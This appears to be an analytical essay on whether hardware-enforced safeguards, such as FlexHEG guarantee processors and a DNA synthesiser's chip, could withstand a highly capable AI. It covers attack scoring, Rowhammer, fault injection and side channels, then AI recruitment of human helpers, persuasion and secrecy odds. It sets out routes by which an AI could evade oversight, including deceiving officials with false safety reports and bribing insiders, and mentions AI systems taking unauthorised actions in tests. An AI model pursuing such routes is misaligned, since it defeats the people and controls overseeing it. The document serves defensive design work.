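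Thousands of such experts working at high speed would test that claim harder. Roche spent time on failed attacks on another part of the signature calculation before he turned to the step that leaked. Thousands of copies could follow every lead at once, so a designer could rely on the claim only if there were no flaw to find. The premise that the AI cannot get helpers unnoticed is harder to judge. The copies could approach many people at the same time, but every approach would give someone a chance to report it.

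If the attacker can discover effects that no human knows, the statements about past attacks remain true but can't predict what its attacks would require, because they cover only known methods. The resemblance between new chips and old ones also matters less, because this attacker doesn't depend on old methods. It could still fail, because over a network it can affect the chip only through the signals the chip receives, and perhaps no series of signals does what it wants.

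### How certifiers score an attack

The certifiers' attack-potential score treats the different requirements of an attack separately, which helps to show how much an AI's intelligence might contribute. The current rules for smartcards and similar devices are version 2, dated 16 December 2025, according to the EU cybersecurity agency's web page for them, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024). The details below come from the text of version 2 that the European Cybersecurity Certification Group endorsed in March 2025.

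Evaluators add the points for finding an attack to those for repeating it on another device. They assume that a different person repeats the attack with a full set of instructions. Each pair in the table lists the points for finding first.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months, in justified cases, 6/10 |
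| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
| Access to samples | Under 10 devices 0/0; under 30, 1/2; under 100, 2/4; over 100, 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
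| Special practice samples | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

Equipment counts as standard up to about €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that, though evaluators also consider how easily an attacker could rent it. "Practice samples" are devices on which the attacker can load known keys or switch off protections. If finding the attack reveals a master key shared by every device, repeating the attack adds nothing to the score. The PlayStation 3 signing key would have been an example.

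A device's rating depends on the easiest successful attack against it. If that attack scores 15 points or less, the device gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the device resists attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate", and 31 or more "high". If evaluators judge any factor "not practical", the attack counts as high regardless of its other points. *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, matches moderate and high potential to the top two levels of vulnerability testing, the levels that Infineon's chips had passed.

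### The YubiKey attack, scored twice

The following scores apply those definitions to Roche's account and are not an official rating. Finding the attack took over a month and required an expert able to devise a new method. Roche worked from public information and needed fewer than ten devices. ENISA lists equipment for recording electromagnetic signals as specialised. The practice card was on open sale, but its use as a stand-in for a YubiKey was not public knowledge, and the rules treat such a card as restricted. Repeating the attack would take less than a day and require a proficient operator and the same type of equipment.

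| Factor | Finding | Repeating | Finding, reduced | Repeating, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Practice samples | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The ordinary score is 24, or enhanced-basic, but some of the choices behind it are debatable. An evaluator might allow over four months and require experts in two fields to find the attack, then require an expert and slightly more than a day to repeat it. Those changes would raise the total to 30, one point short of high.

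The last two columns set elapsed time, expertise and knowledge of the design to their lowest values, as if the attacker's intelligence had removed the need for all three. The total falls to 9, well below the lowest rating, and the remaining points are for a probe, an oscilloscope and a practice card. This slightly overstates the reduction, because some of the time went on physical measurement. Roche's first 1,000 recordings took about seven hours, and a more intelligent attacker could not have made them faster on the same bench, so 10 is a fairer total.

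With those three factors at zero, an attack can score at most $9 + 15 = 24$ for samples and equipment. A chip package that is very hard to remove can add up to 6 points, for a total of 30. So no device could earn a high rating against this attacker without points for practice samples or a factor rated "not practical".

This suggests that designers should put more effort into restricting practice samples than into keeping the design secret. Secrecy about the design adds nothing to the reduced score, which makes FlexHEG's plan to publish its design look less risky. If no similar card had been on sale and practice chips had been as closely guarded as the scale allows, the reduced total would have been 16 instead of 9. Making fewer devices also helps, because ENISA's limit on how many samples an attacker could practically obtain depends on how many devices exist. If a manufacturer makes $n$ of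 them, the limit for finding an attack is $n/(1 + (\log_{10} n)^2)$, up to a maximum of 2,000. For 1,000 chips, the limit is 100. An attacker who could simulate the chip accurately from its published design might need fewer samples, though a simulation may miss the physical leaks that matter.

### What the scale cannot express

The reduced score also leaves out an AI's main handicap, which is that it needs someone to handle the device and hold the probe. Under "access", evaluators count how many devices the attack uses up, and an attack that needs fewer than ten scores zero. They assume the attacker can buy one and put it on a bench. An AI without helpers can't do that, so for it even one YubiKey might be "not practical", and the same attack would then count as high instead of 9.

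Expertise is also partly practical skill. ENISA classes operating a focused ion beam as expert work even when the attack is simple and well documented, and notes that few people can run the most specialised tools. An AI could tell a novice what to do next, but the scale doesn't measure how much practice good instructions would replace.

The categories also reflect how long attacks take people. As a general guide, ENISA suggests treating an attack as impractical if it takes longer than about three to five years, by which time issuers normally replace a generation of cards. If a bank cancels a lost card within days, even an attack that takes a week is useless. A faster attacker could complete some otherwise impractical attacks within those limits.

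An attack that nobody has thought of can't be scored. Before Roche's work, evaluators had no attack on Infineon's inversion routine to score, and the chips kept their ratings. Afterwards, some products with German certificates apparently needed recertification with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK: More products vulnerable to cloning attack*. ENISA describes its catalogue of attacks as a snapshot and encourages laboratories to look for new ones. A high rating therefore means that competent people found no easier attack in the time they had, and it doesn't limit what an attacker who finds one could do.

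The scale is also less developed for software attacks, which an AI could try without handling the device. In slides from May 2026, a working group of GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure devices, said it still needed a meaningful way to rate software attacks.

### Where an AI fits among human adversaries

Proposals for AI chips usually classify attackers by who they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly modify firmware or disguise their workloads, and signed firmware with a properly enforced secure start-up can in principle stop them. Well-resourced non-state groups could also measure side channels or inject faults with commercially available tools. States could edit circuits with ion beams, reverse-engineer whole chips or, more seriously, insert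 a backdoor at the factory into every chip in a production run.

Ansari concluded that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. It should make cheating more expensive than complying for firms and non-state groups, and it should ensure that a state's tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, much as nuclear safeguards do.

An AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these tiers, because skill and physical means rise together from one tier to the next. A superhuman AI might know more than any state's laboratory but have less access than the smallest firm, which owns the chips it wants to unlock. If the AI worked for one of these actors, it would add its skill to their means. A firm that would otherwise have attacked only the firmware could try a side-channel attack once it had bought a probe and an oscilloscope. The firm would still lack a state's ion beams and influence over factories.

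The recommended defences also depend on motives that an AI may not share. A firm that cheats to save money stops when cheating costs more than it saves, and a state may hold back because inspectors will return. An AI that wanted one dangerous strand of DNA might not care about the cost, or about an inspector finding the broken seal a month later.

Ansari also argued that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state, and Petrie likewise aimed mainly to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. But at Tarnovsky's figures of six or seven hours a chip and $350 an hour for the microscope, attacking 10,000 chips would cost $21 million to $24.5 million in microscope time. The billion-dollar clandestine project that Petrie took as his main adversary could easily afford that. Scale therefore protects new chips only if they are far more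 expensive to attack than Tarnovsky's was, as Petrie's thousands of blocks might make them. It does not protect the synthesiser, because the attacker has to defeat only one machine.

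## Physical access and laboratory equipment

Some attacks have needed much less access than holding the chip, although the upper-bound argument starts from the claim that every defeat of a well-defended chip required someone to hold it. An AI's access also depends on the work people give it. An AI that designs DNA can only send data to the synthesiser's chip, but if an AI writes programs for an AI accelerator, its code may run a few millimetres from the guarantee processor.

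### From a network connection to a laboratory

| Access | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | Send messages to the machine and time its replies | TPM-Fail's recovery of a signing key |
| Right to submit inputs | Choose the orders, proofs or commands that the chip processes | Bond and Clayton's attack on the IBM 4758 |
| Code on the same machine | Run programs that share memory, power or a processor with the chip | Rowhammer, described below |
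| A person nearby with simple tools | Plug in a cheap circuit board or disturb the supply voltage | The memory interposers of 2025 |
| Possession in a laboratory | Open the chip, probe its wires and ruin samples while learning | Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip |

These rows show the access needed to carry out an attack, but developing one may require more. The PlayStation hackers needed their own consoles to find Sony's signing key, but anyone could use the key afterwards. Similarly, even if the hospital's machine is locked up, someone could buy a second synthesiser, take its chip apart and find a flaw that works over a network.

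The AI is in the second row by design, because the synthesiser's chip has to accept its orders and proofs. In the simplest version the AI gets no further, since the chip runs only its own program and treats a proof as data. Proof-carrying code would let the AI reach the third row, because the machine would run software the AI had written, and a proof about the software's logic might not cover its physical effects on nearby memory. Running that software on a different processor from the checker would keep the AI out of the third row.

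The guarantee processor's task is harder because the AI may run on the accelerator that the processor guards. This doesn't automatically let the AI run programs of its choice. A language model is a large collection of numbers that other people's programs multiply together, and the model doesn't normally decide how those programs use memory. But a model that writes code for accelerators falls in the third row once somebody runs its code on the guarded accelerator.

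Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be secure against non-invasive attacks, which don't open the device, because an attacker can repeat them on many devices. For invasive attacks, they asked only for resistance, backed by tamper evidence or a tamper response. Attacks by software on the accelerator count as non-invasive.

### Flipping bits by reading memory

Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of bits many times a second. Reading one row very rapidly makes the charges in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a bit there loses enough charge before the next refresh, it flips, even though no program wrote to it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. The most vulnerable chips they tested flipped bits after about 139,000 accesses between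 refreshes. By 2020, fewer than 10,000 were enough on some newer chips, which store bits closer together.

A Rowhammer attacker must be able to make the machine read memory very quickly, and the neighbouring row must hold something worth changing. Google researchers met both conditions in 2015. They flipped bits in the tables that control which memory each program may use, which let an ordinary program take over the computer. In 2018 a group at VU Amsterdam and the University of Cyprus caused flips over a fast network without running code on the target. They used network cards that give one machine direct access to another's memory.

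In 2025, a University of Toronto team extended Rowhammer to graphics processors with GPUHammer, which they demonstrated on an Nvidia A6000. The attacker's code had to share the processor with the victim's. The team found eight bit flips, and a single well-placed one cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. An attacker could use this to sabotage someone else's model, but not to get past a guard.

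The attacks of April 2026 were more serious. Schneier (2026) relayed reports that two independent teams had flipped bits in the memory of Nvidia graphics cards and gained control of all the host computer's memory. Code confined to the graphics card could therefore take over the main processor. Both attacks worked only with the computer's IOMMU off, which is the default setting. The IOMMU limits which memory a plug-in card can reach. A third attack followed the next day. Paul's Security Weekly's *AI Makes All Bug Shallow?* also listed a new Rowhammer attack, GPUBreach, that "gives you root" (full administrator rights).

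These results matter most for the version of FlexHEG that would be quickest to deploy, in which the guarantee software runs on the processor that manages the accelerators. An AI with access only to the accelerator might reach that processor, although a secure enclave could still protect the guarantee software. The cards in the April attacks used GDDR memory, while Petrie and Aarne note that all leading AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory. It is unclear whether the same attack would work on that type of memory.

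Turning on the IOMMU blocks the route that the two teams used. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair single errors, also helps. Nvidia recommended it after GPUHammer, although it can slow some AI work by up to 10%. Giving the checker or guarantee processor its own memory, which outside code can't reach, is a stronger defence. Static memory on the chip is a good choice because it holds each bit in a small circuit rather than as a charge that leaks away.

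A long proof might not fit in protected memory and might have to be stored in ordinary memory. A bit flip before checking would do little harm, since the checker would check the altered proof. But a bit flip in the order after checking could be disastrous, because the chip could then act on an order it had never checked. The chip should therefore copy the order into protected memory, check that copy and act on the same copy.

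### Changing and measuring voltage with software

Processors save energy by lowering their voltage and clock speed when the workload is light, and on many of them software can control these settings. In 2017 researchers at Columbia University exploited this in an attack called CLKSCREW. Their code, which controlled a phone's operating system, ran the processor too fast for its voltage. The resulting errors let them extract a key from the phone's protected area and load their own program into it. Plundervolt, which researchers from Birmingham, KU Leuven and TU Graz published in 2019, also required control of the operating system. It lowered the voltage of Intel processors and recovered encryption keys from secure enclaves. Intel responded with an update that disabled the voltage control.

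Disabling the control may not be enough if the attacker's program and the guarantee processor share a power supply. In 2018 a group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology put an attacker's circuit and a victim's circuit on the same reprogrammable chip. The attacker's circuit drew power in bursts, making the shared voltage dip, and the group recovered the victim's encryption key from the errors this caused. An AI writing accelerator programs couldn't design its own circuits, but it could vary the large currents that accelerators draw by changing the workload. A guarantee processor therefore needs its own voltage regulator and clock, and a detector that halts it when the voltage leaves the safe range.

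Software can also read power consumption, so a program can carry out a side-channel attack that would otherwise need laboratory equipment. Intel processors report their own energy use, and until 2020 ordinary programs on Linux could read the figures. In the PLATYPUS attack, published that year, an attacker with control of the operating system used the figures to recover an RSA key from an enclave within 100 minutes. Recovering an AES key took between 26 and 277 hours. Intel and the Linux developers then restricted access to the figures and made them less precise for enclaves.

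Hertzbleed, published in 2022, worked without the energy figures. Modern processors adjust their speed to stay within power limits, so a calculation that uses more power can take longer. By timing a server's replies, the researchers recovered complete keys for SIKE, an encryption scheme then being considered as a standard, in 36 hours from one implementation and 89 from another. The attack required only a connection and the right to submit inputs, which are the first two rows of the table. A chip that always runs at the same speed does not have this leak.

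FlexHEG designers should also be careful with their own sensors. According to Petrie and Aarne, an existing prototype monitors an accelerator through high-resolution power measurements. If the guarantee processor shared the accelerator's power supply, and the accelerator's software could read the sensors, the AI might use them to learn about the guarantee processor's keys.

Sharing a processor creates further leaks. Fast processors predict which instructions come next and run them early, and wrong predictions leave traces that another program can detect by timing. Spectre attacks exploit these traces. Eclypsium's *Exploring BMC Vulnerabilities* discusses MIT research that demonstrated a practical Spectre attack on AMD's Zen 2 processors despite modern Linux protections. A guard can avoid the problem by running only its own firmware on a dedicated processor.

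### Where to put the guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne considered several positions for the guarantee processor, and the best one depends on whether the attacker has tools or only code. They found the small processors already on AI chips especially promising. Nvidia reportedly includes 10 to 40 of them on each chip, and some can access everything on it, including the memory controllers. An attacker with tools would struggle to interfere with signals inside the chip. But such a processor might share power, memory or a clock with the AI's code, which makes it a poor choice against an AI that can attack only through software.

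A replacement network card has its own processor and sits on the main path for data between machines. Amazon already uses such cards to isolate its cloud customers from one another. Code on the accelerator would have fewer ways to disturb the card, but a person could remove it more easily. A server's management module would also be easy to replace with a FlexHEG version, but an attacker could more easily feed it false readings because it is off the main data path.

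A purpose-built guard on the same silicon, with separate memory, power and clock, would combine most of these strengths but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimated that integrated guards would displace unguarded accelerators in frontier AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer began work on them. They also suggested having three guarantee processors from different makers vote on each decision. Voting would help against a fault in one processor, but a voltage dip could affect all three if they shared a power supply.

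### Which laboratory steps are computation

An AI might do the computation in a physical attack much faster than people, but not the work on samples. To reconstruct a chip's layout, for example, someone has to remove the package, grind away the layers one at a time and photograph each under a microscope, and a slip can destroy the sample. Software can then align the images, trace the wires and work out what the circuits do. FlexHEG's published design would spare an attacker most of the sample work and most of the image analysis.

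Side-channel attacks are also only partly physical. People must place the probe and the chip must perform the operation many times, but interpreting the recordings is computation. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes AgentSCA, a system in which a language model reads a description of the hardware, writes measurement scripts and improves them using statistics from each test. The survey argues that such agents reduce the expertise and cost these attacks require. The attacker still needs physical access to a chip.

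In fault injection the computation lies mainly in choosing the settings. DatanoiseTV's *Fault injection* lists three for a voltage glitch, namely when to lower the voltage, for how long and by how much. If there are $N$ combinations, the attacker tries each $a$ times, and the equipment makes $r$ attempts a second, a full search takes

$$T = \frac{Na}{r}.$$

Suppose an attacker has to search 1,000 possible moments, 20 durations and 10 depths, or 200,000 combinations, with 1,000 attempts at each. An automated attack on a hardened ESP32, a cheap microcontroller, managed about 3.4 attempts a second. At that rate the search would take nearly two years. If the attacker worked out from the firmware that only 100 combinations were worth trying, it would take about eight hours. An AI could reduce the number of combinations by reasoning, but it couldn't make the chip restart faster. A thousand copies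 of the AI sharing one bench would have to take turns, and more benches would require more chips and equipment.

AI systems can already do some of the reasoning about where inducing a hardware fault would help an attacker. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes agents that look for flaws in the firmware and circuit designs of roots of trust, the components that verify a machine's software at start-up. Some of these flaws are missing countermeasures, such as a comparison with no protection against induced faults. The agents ran their tests on development computers, not on the chips, so the tests didn't measure how often an induced fault would succeed on real hardware.

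Even a small proof checker has points that an attacker could target by inducing hardware faults. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that, in simulations, 20 lines of C code can have about 20 exploitable fault possibilities. At the same rate, a 300-line checker would have about 300, though the rate must vary a great deal with the code. Proving the code correct doesn't remove them, because the proof holds only if the processor executes each instruction properly.

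Dedicated countermeasures have not always been enough either. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks that defeated the start-up protections of the RP2350, a microcontroller designed to resist fault injection. The methods included voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and a laser. Keysight describes the laser attack, in which Kévin Courdesses exploited the interval between loading the firmware and checking it. The chip checked the signature on valid firmware but started a modified version.

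Published designs make these targets easier to find. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how the security team Ledger Donjon read the chip's source code and identified the final comparison in its signature check as a promising target. The team used laser pulses to bypass that check, although the chip's stored secrets remained protected. For a provable contract, bypassing the check is worse than exposing the secrets, because the machine would act on an order that nobody had approved.

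Other attempts fail. Despite careful analysis and simulation, Ambre Iooss could not get a Qualcomm phone processor to run unsigned code (it4sec, *Fault injection attacks on the Snapdragon 845*).

### An AI agent attacks an ESP32

By May 2026 an AI agent had carried out a fault-injection attack on real hardware. *Bitlocker Bypass* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026), the authors' podcast notes for 14 May, lists a project called *AI-FI* that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to bypass secure boot on an ESP32 chip. Secure boot is supposed to make the chip reject software without a valid signature, so bypassing it resembles making a provable contract accept an unauthorised order.

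People had done preparatory work for the agent. The project's title refers to "giving Claude Code glitch skills", and a skill in Claude Code is a package of instructions and scripts the agent can use. People must also have supplied a working bench, because an agent can't obtain a board or wire it to glitching equipment.

The project's creators said that they used the agent to "reproduce" an attack, so in the certifiers' terms it repeated an attack rather than finding one. Researchers had been bypassing the ESP32's secure start-up since 2019. In *Fatal Fury On ESP32*, LimitedResults (2019) worked on a $15 development board and set aside three months of spare time to break the chip's protections one by one. Ringzer0's training course *The Art of Fault Injection* now covers several ESP32 attacks. DatanoiseTV estimates that a glitching campaign can take hours on a previously attacked chip and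 weeks on a new one.

The target was also easy by the standards of tamper-resistant hardware. The ESP32 has no tamper-responsive enclosure, and its early versions could be broken with simple voltage glitches. So the demonstration is good evidence that an agent can operate a bench and interpret its results, but weak evidence that one could defeat a sealed guarantee processor. Espressif, which makes the ESP32, still discounts attacks that need this kind of access. Its *Security Advisory Concerning AES Key Recovery Using Voltage Fault Injection on ESP32-S3* (2026) rated a later attack as low-impact, partly because each recovered key is temporary and belongs to one device.

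A talk by the veteran hardware hacker Adam Laurie suggests that AI can help with more than repetition. According to the conference summary of *AI go Beep Boop!* (Laurie, 2026), he had spent six weeks on failed automated glitching before a conversation with ChatGPT reduced the job to seven minutes. He then built an AI-directed attack platform around a $7 circuit board and demonstrated it live. Six weeks is more than 8,000 times as long as seven minutes, but the ratio is weak evidence about AI in general, because the original search wasn't working, Laurie was already an expert, and this was only one chip. Still, it is the sort of gain to expect when good advice reduces $N$.

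In *Glitching Edge AI*, professional testers van Woudenberg and Velegalati use voltage faults to make the AI chips in cameras and drones miss objects or detect ones that aren't there. They say exploring the settings by hand is slow, and show how language-model agents can automate the attack.

### How far robots can do the work

Robots have begun to do some of the handling, mostly of circuit boards. AutoProber, which the hardware hacker Jon Gaines released in April 2026, combines a microscope with a computer-controlled probe. An AI agent can use it to map a board and touch selected contacts. The distance between microscope and probe must be measured on the machine itself before any real probing, and the instructions warn against making up the calibration values. Summercon's *Teaching Robots to Reverse Engineer Hardware* announces a robot that scans boards, identifies their components and extracts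 firmware under human supervision.

More general machines still learn from people. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes a small robot from MicroFactory that can switch between grippers, soldering irons and other tools. A person shows it a task, and within hours it has a program for repeating it. This suits repetitive factory work much better than a first attempt on an unfamiliar chip, when nobody yet knows what to demonstrate.

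AI has advanced further in diagnosing faulty electronics than in handling them. In *An Agentic Workflow for Quality Control of Front-end Electronics*, Zhang (2026) tested two ways of using AI at Brookhaven National Laboratory to find out why electronics for physics experiments had failed their checks, and one reached expert level. The AI's task was to interpret test results, and Zhang still described quality control as labour-intensive.

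None of these robots comes close to doing Tarnovsky's work. The contacts on a circuit board are often a few tenths of a millimetre wide, but he worked on features smaller than 200 nanometres, about a thousand times finer. An AI could control much of an ion-beam machine by computer once a sample was in place. To do the whole job without people, a laboratory would also have to automate every step between instruments and recover from broken samples.

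Board-level attacks, such as voltage glitches and interposers, are the ones robots could take over soonest. An enclosure that covers the whole board and destroys its keys when breached would prevent a simple robot from carrying them out. On unsealed hardware, the main obstacle is getting the robot and the target into the same room. An AI that gained control of an automated bench over a network could practise on whatever chips the staff had loaded. It could use the results against the hospital's synthesiser only if the attack worked remotely or someone carried it out on site.

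## People who might act for the AI

No robot can yet do Tarnovsky's work, so an AI would need human helpers to open a sealed chip. The upper-bound argument assumes that the AI couldn't get their help without somebody noticing. Whether that is right depends on how many helpers it needs, what it asks of them and how much they know.

### What helpers could do to the synthesiser

Willing allies want the plan to succeed. They may share the AI's aim, or they may want the dangerous DNA for themselves and use the AI as an adviser. An ally could buy the same model of synthesiser that the hospital uses and attack its chip at home, following the AI's instructions. Allies have good reason to keep quiet, but the AI can't choose their skills, and few people can operate an ion beam.

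If the AI had money, it could hire a specialist. A specialist who knew the purpose could bring years of practice and perhaps access to a laboratory, but could also go to the police or demand more money. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal analysis, Krook (2026) notes that an AI agent can hire people through online platforms only once a user has given it payment details or login credentials.

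Other paid workers might not know what they were helping with. Commercial laboratories open and photograph chips for customers investigating a fault or checking whether a competitor has copied a circuit. Such a laboratory could do much of the groundwork for an attack on the synthesiser's chip while believing it was an ordinary job. Krook compares this to a heist film in which only the organiser knows the whole plan, and argues that a worker's criminal liability would probably depend on what the worker knew. Unwitting helpers are less useful for the last step, because a stranger asking for access to a hospital's synthesiser will attract questions.

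Insiders could make the laboratory work unnecessary. An official at the biosafety authority could sign the order, or a hospital technician could connect a different controller to the pumps. The AI might bribe or threaten them, but deception is the hardest for the hardware to guard against. If the AI uses a false safety report to convince the official that a sequence is harmless, the signature and the proof are both genuine, and the chip, working as intended, makes the dangerous strand.

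### The people behind the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro turned to hardware partly because an AI could manipulate people, but people design, manufacture, ship, install and guard the hardware, and others write the specification and hold the keys. Tegmark and Omohundro would control changes to the rules with a second device, a "provable meta-contract", which might enforce a voting procedure. An AI could try to persuade or bribe the voters.

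The hardware reduces the problem in two ways. First, an AI can't have corrupted people who finished their work before it existed, so a chip built five years ago and never updated is safer in this respect than one that receives new rules every month. Second, other people can inspect what designers and factory workers produce before anyone relies on it, whereas an operator who opens a valve may do the harm at once.

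The biosafety official gets neither benefit, because they have to judge each new sequence while the AI is running, and the machine may act on their signature within minutes. The chip protects against a laboratory worker who has been persuaded, but the official is as exposed to persuasion as before.

### AI systems that hire people

AI agents have already recruited staff openly. Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run small businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). When the company's café needed a barista, another agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

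Andon Labs made hiring much easier for Luna than it would be for an AI acting alone. The company is the shop workers' legal employer. Its founders signed the lease and gave Luna a $100,000 budget and access to a credit card, and its staff still approve significant purchases, Moneywise reports. One of the two people Luna hired had been wary because of AI scams. These cases are good evidence that an AI can handle interviews and job offers, but they provide little evidence about whether it could recruit without the backing of a real company.

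RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for individual tasks. Semafor cited a count of more than 11,000 job advertisements and described an agent that paid someone to deliver beer to a convention when supplies ran low. Demand may be weaker than that count suggests. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

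The most careful study of the site is Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), which covers all 303 advertisements publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through software interfaces rather than the ordinary website. Typical pay was $25 per worker. Two people independently classified the advertisements and found requests for mass-produced accounts, impersonation of a job candidate and help with login codes.

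Several of the tasks seemed harmless. One automated system advertised seven times for people to phone an organisation such as a public library, ask about its opening hours and submit the answer to a program. Workers saw only the immediate task, and the site labelled the advertiser as human in 300 of the 303 cases. An AI might use unwitting helpers against a chip in the same way, by asking for information that seems too dull to report.

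The study also has limits. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out human operators behind the software, and at least some of the abuse came from people using the ordinary website. Advertisers had filled only 0.8% of the 12,049 places on offer by one of the paper's counts, and about 2.4% by another. None of the tasks the paper describes involved attacking hardware.

An AI that hires strangers also has to check their work. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and verifying human workers across institutions. Some laboratory work would be fairly easy to verify, because the AI could test whether recordings of a chip's power draw reveal the key. The AI would find it much harder to tell whether a helper had spoken to the police.

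### How persuasive AI systems are

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first released in June 2026. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

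The toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After training against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters returned and still lost by 4.1 points.

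Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more text in less time. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI restricted to human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

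That finding is worrying for anyone who must judge an AI's safety report on a DNA sequence. But the participants had no particular reason to check what they read, whereas a biosafety official has colleagues, reference databases and time. An official who refuses to decide during the conversation reduces the AI's advantage in speed.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

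When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. A short-lived effect could still be enough to get an official to sign an order, which takes only a moment. A technician who had to keep a secret for months would have time to reconsider. The AI could keep talking to the technician, but the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

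### From a £1 donation to a crime

Nobody in those experiments risked more than £1, and the charity was respectable. Someone who helped to break a safeguard on a DNA synthesiser could go to prison, and would be acting against their employer or their conscience. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that results may differ when the stakes are higher. They also note that the participants had volunteered, were talking to strangers and communicated only by text.

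There is little evidence about persuading people to commit serious crimes. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in December 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and told him he could do it. He was later arrested on royal grounds with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he went ahead. Chail was mentally ill and had already formed his intention, so the case is evidence that a chatbot can encourage a willing person, but not that it can recruit an unwilling technician.

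In tests, some AI systems have also taken actions that nobody had authorised, so it is unsafe to assume that an AI would look for helpers only when a person told it to.

### How likely a scheme is to stay secret

A simple calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose that $n$ people know about the scheme and each independently reports it with probability $q$. The chance that nobody reports it is

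$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.2, a scheme with five helpers has about a 33% chance of staying secret, and one with 20 helpers has about a 1% chance. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often people report an AI that tries to recruit them.

Small teams are much more likely to keep the secret, and with two informed helpers the chance is 64%. Unwitting helpers add little risk because they have little to report. If the AI adds ten of them, each with a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone, the chance of keeping the secret falls only to $0.8^2 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 58%. With twelve informed helpers, it would be 7%. An AI skilled enough to replace most of a team's specialists would therefore also find it easier to keep its plan secret.

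Recruitment may be the most dangerous stage for the AI, because people who refuse can report it. If one person in ten agrees, the AI must approach about 20 people to find two helpers. If each of the 18 who refuse has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of secrecy falls from 64% to about 10%. An AI could improve its odds by studying people before contacting them, or by waiting for allies to come to it.

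The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI chooses helpers so well that none reports it, or so badly that each reports it with probability 0.4. The average probability is still 0.2, but 20 helpers now have about a 50% chance of keeping the secret instead of 1%. Requiring the AI to recruit many helpers is therefore strong protection only if their decisions to report are independent.

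The AI can succeed without complete secrecy, as long as it finishes before somebody believes a report and acts on it. This favours attacks that take an afternoon, such as getting one signature, over attacks that take months in a laboratory.

### Defences that rely on people

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve an action. If an AI has a 10% chance of corrupting each of two officials, and their decisions are independent, it has a 1% chance of corrupting both. The protection is weaker if any two members of a larger staff can approve the action. With ten authorised officials, the chance that at least two are corruptible is about 26%, though the AI would risk being reported each time it approached someone who wasn't. Deception can defeat the rule more directly, because the same false safety report may convince both officials.

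Background checks can exclude people with heavy debts or known links to hostile groups. In *Part III* of the FlexHEG reports, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recommend these checks for staff at chip factories, mainly to find connections to intelligence agencies and similar adversaries. But an AI may first contact an employee years after the check, and an honest employee whom it later deceives has nothing in their past for a check to find.

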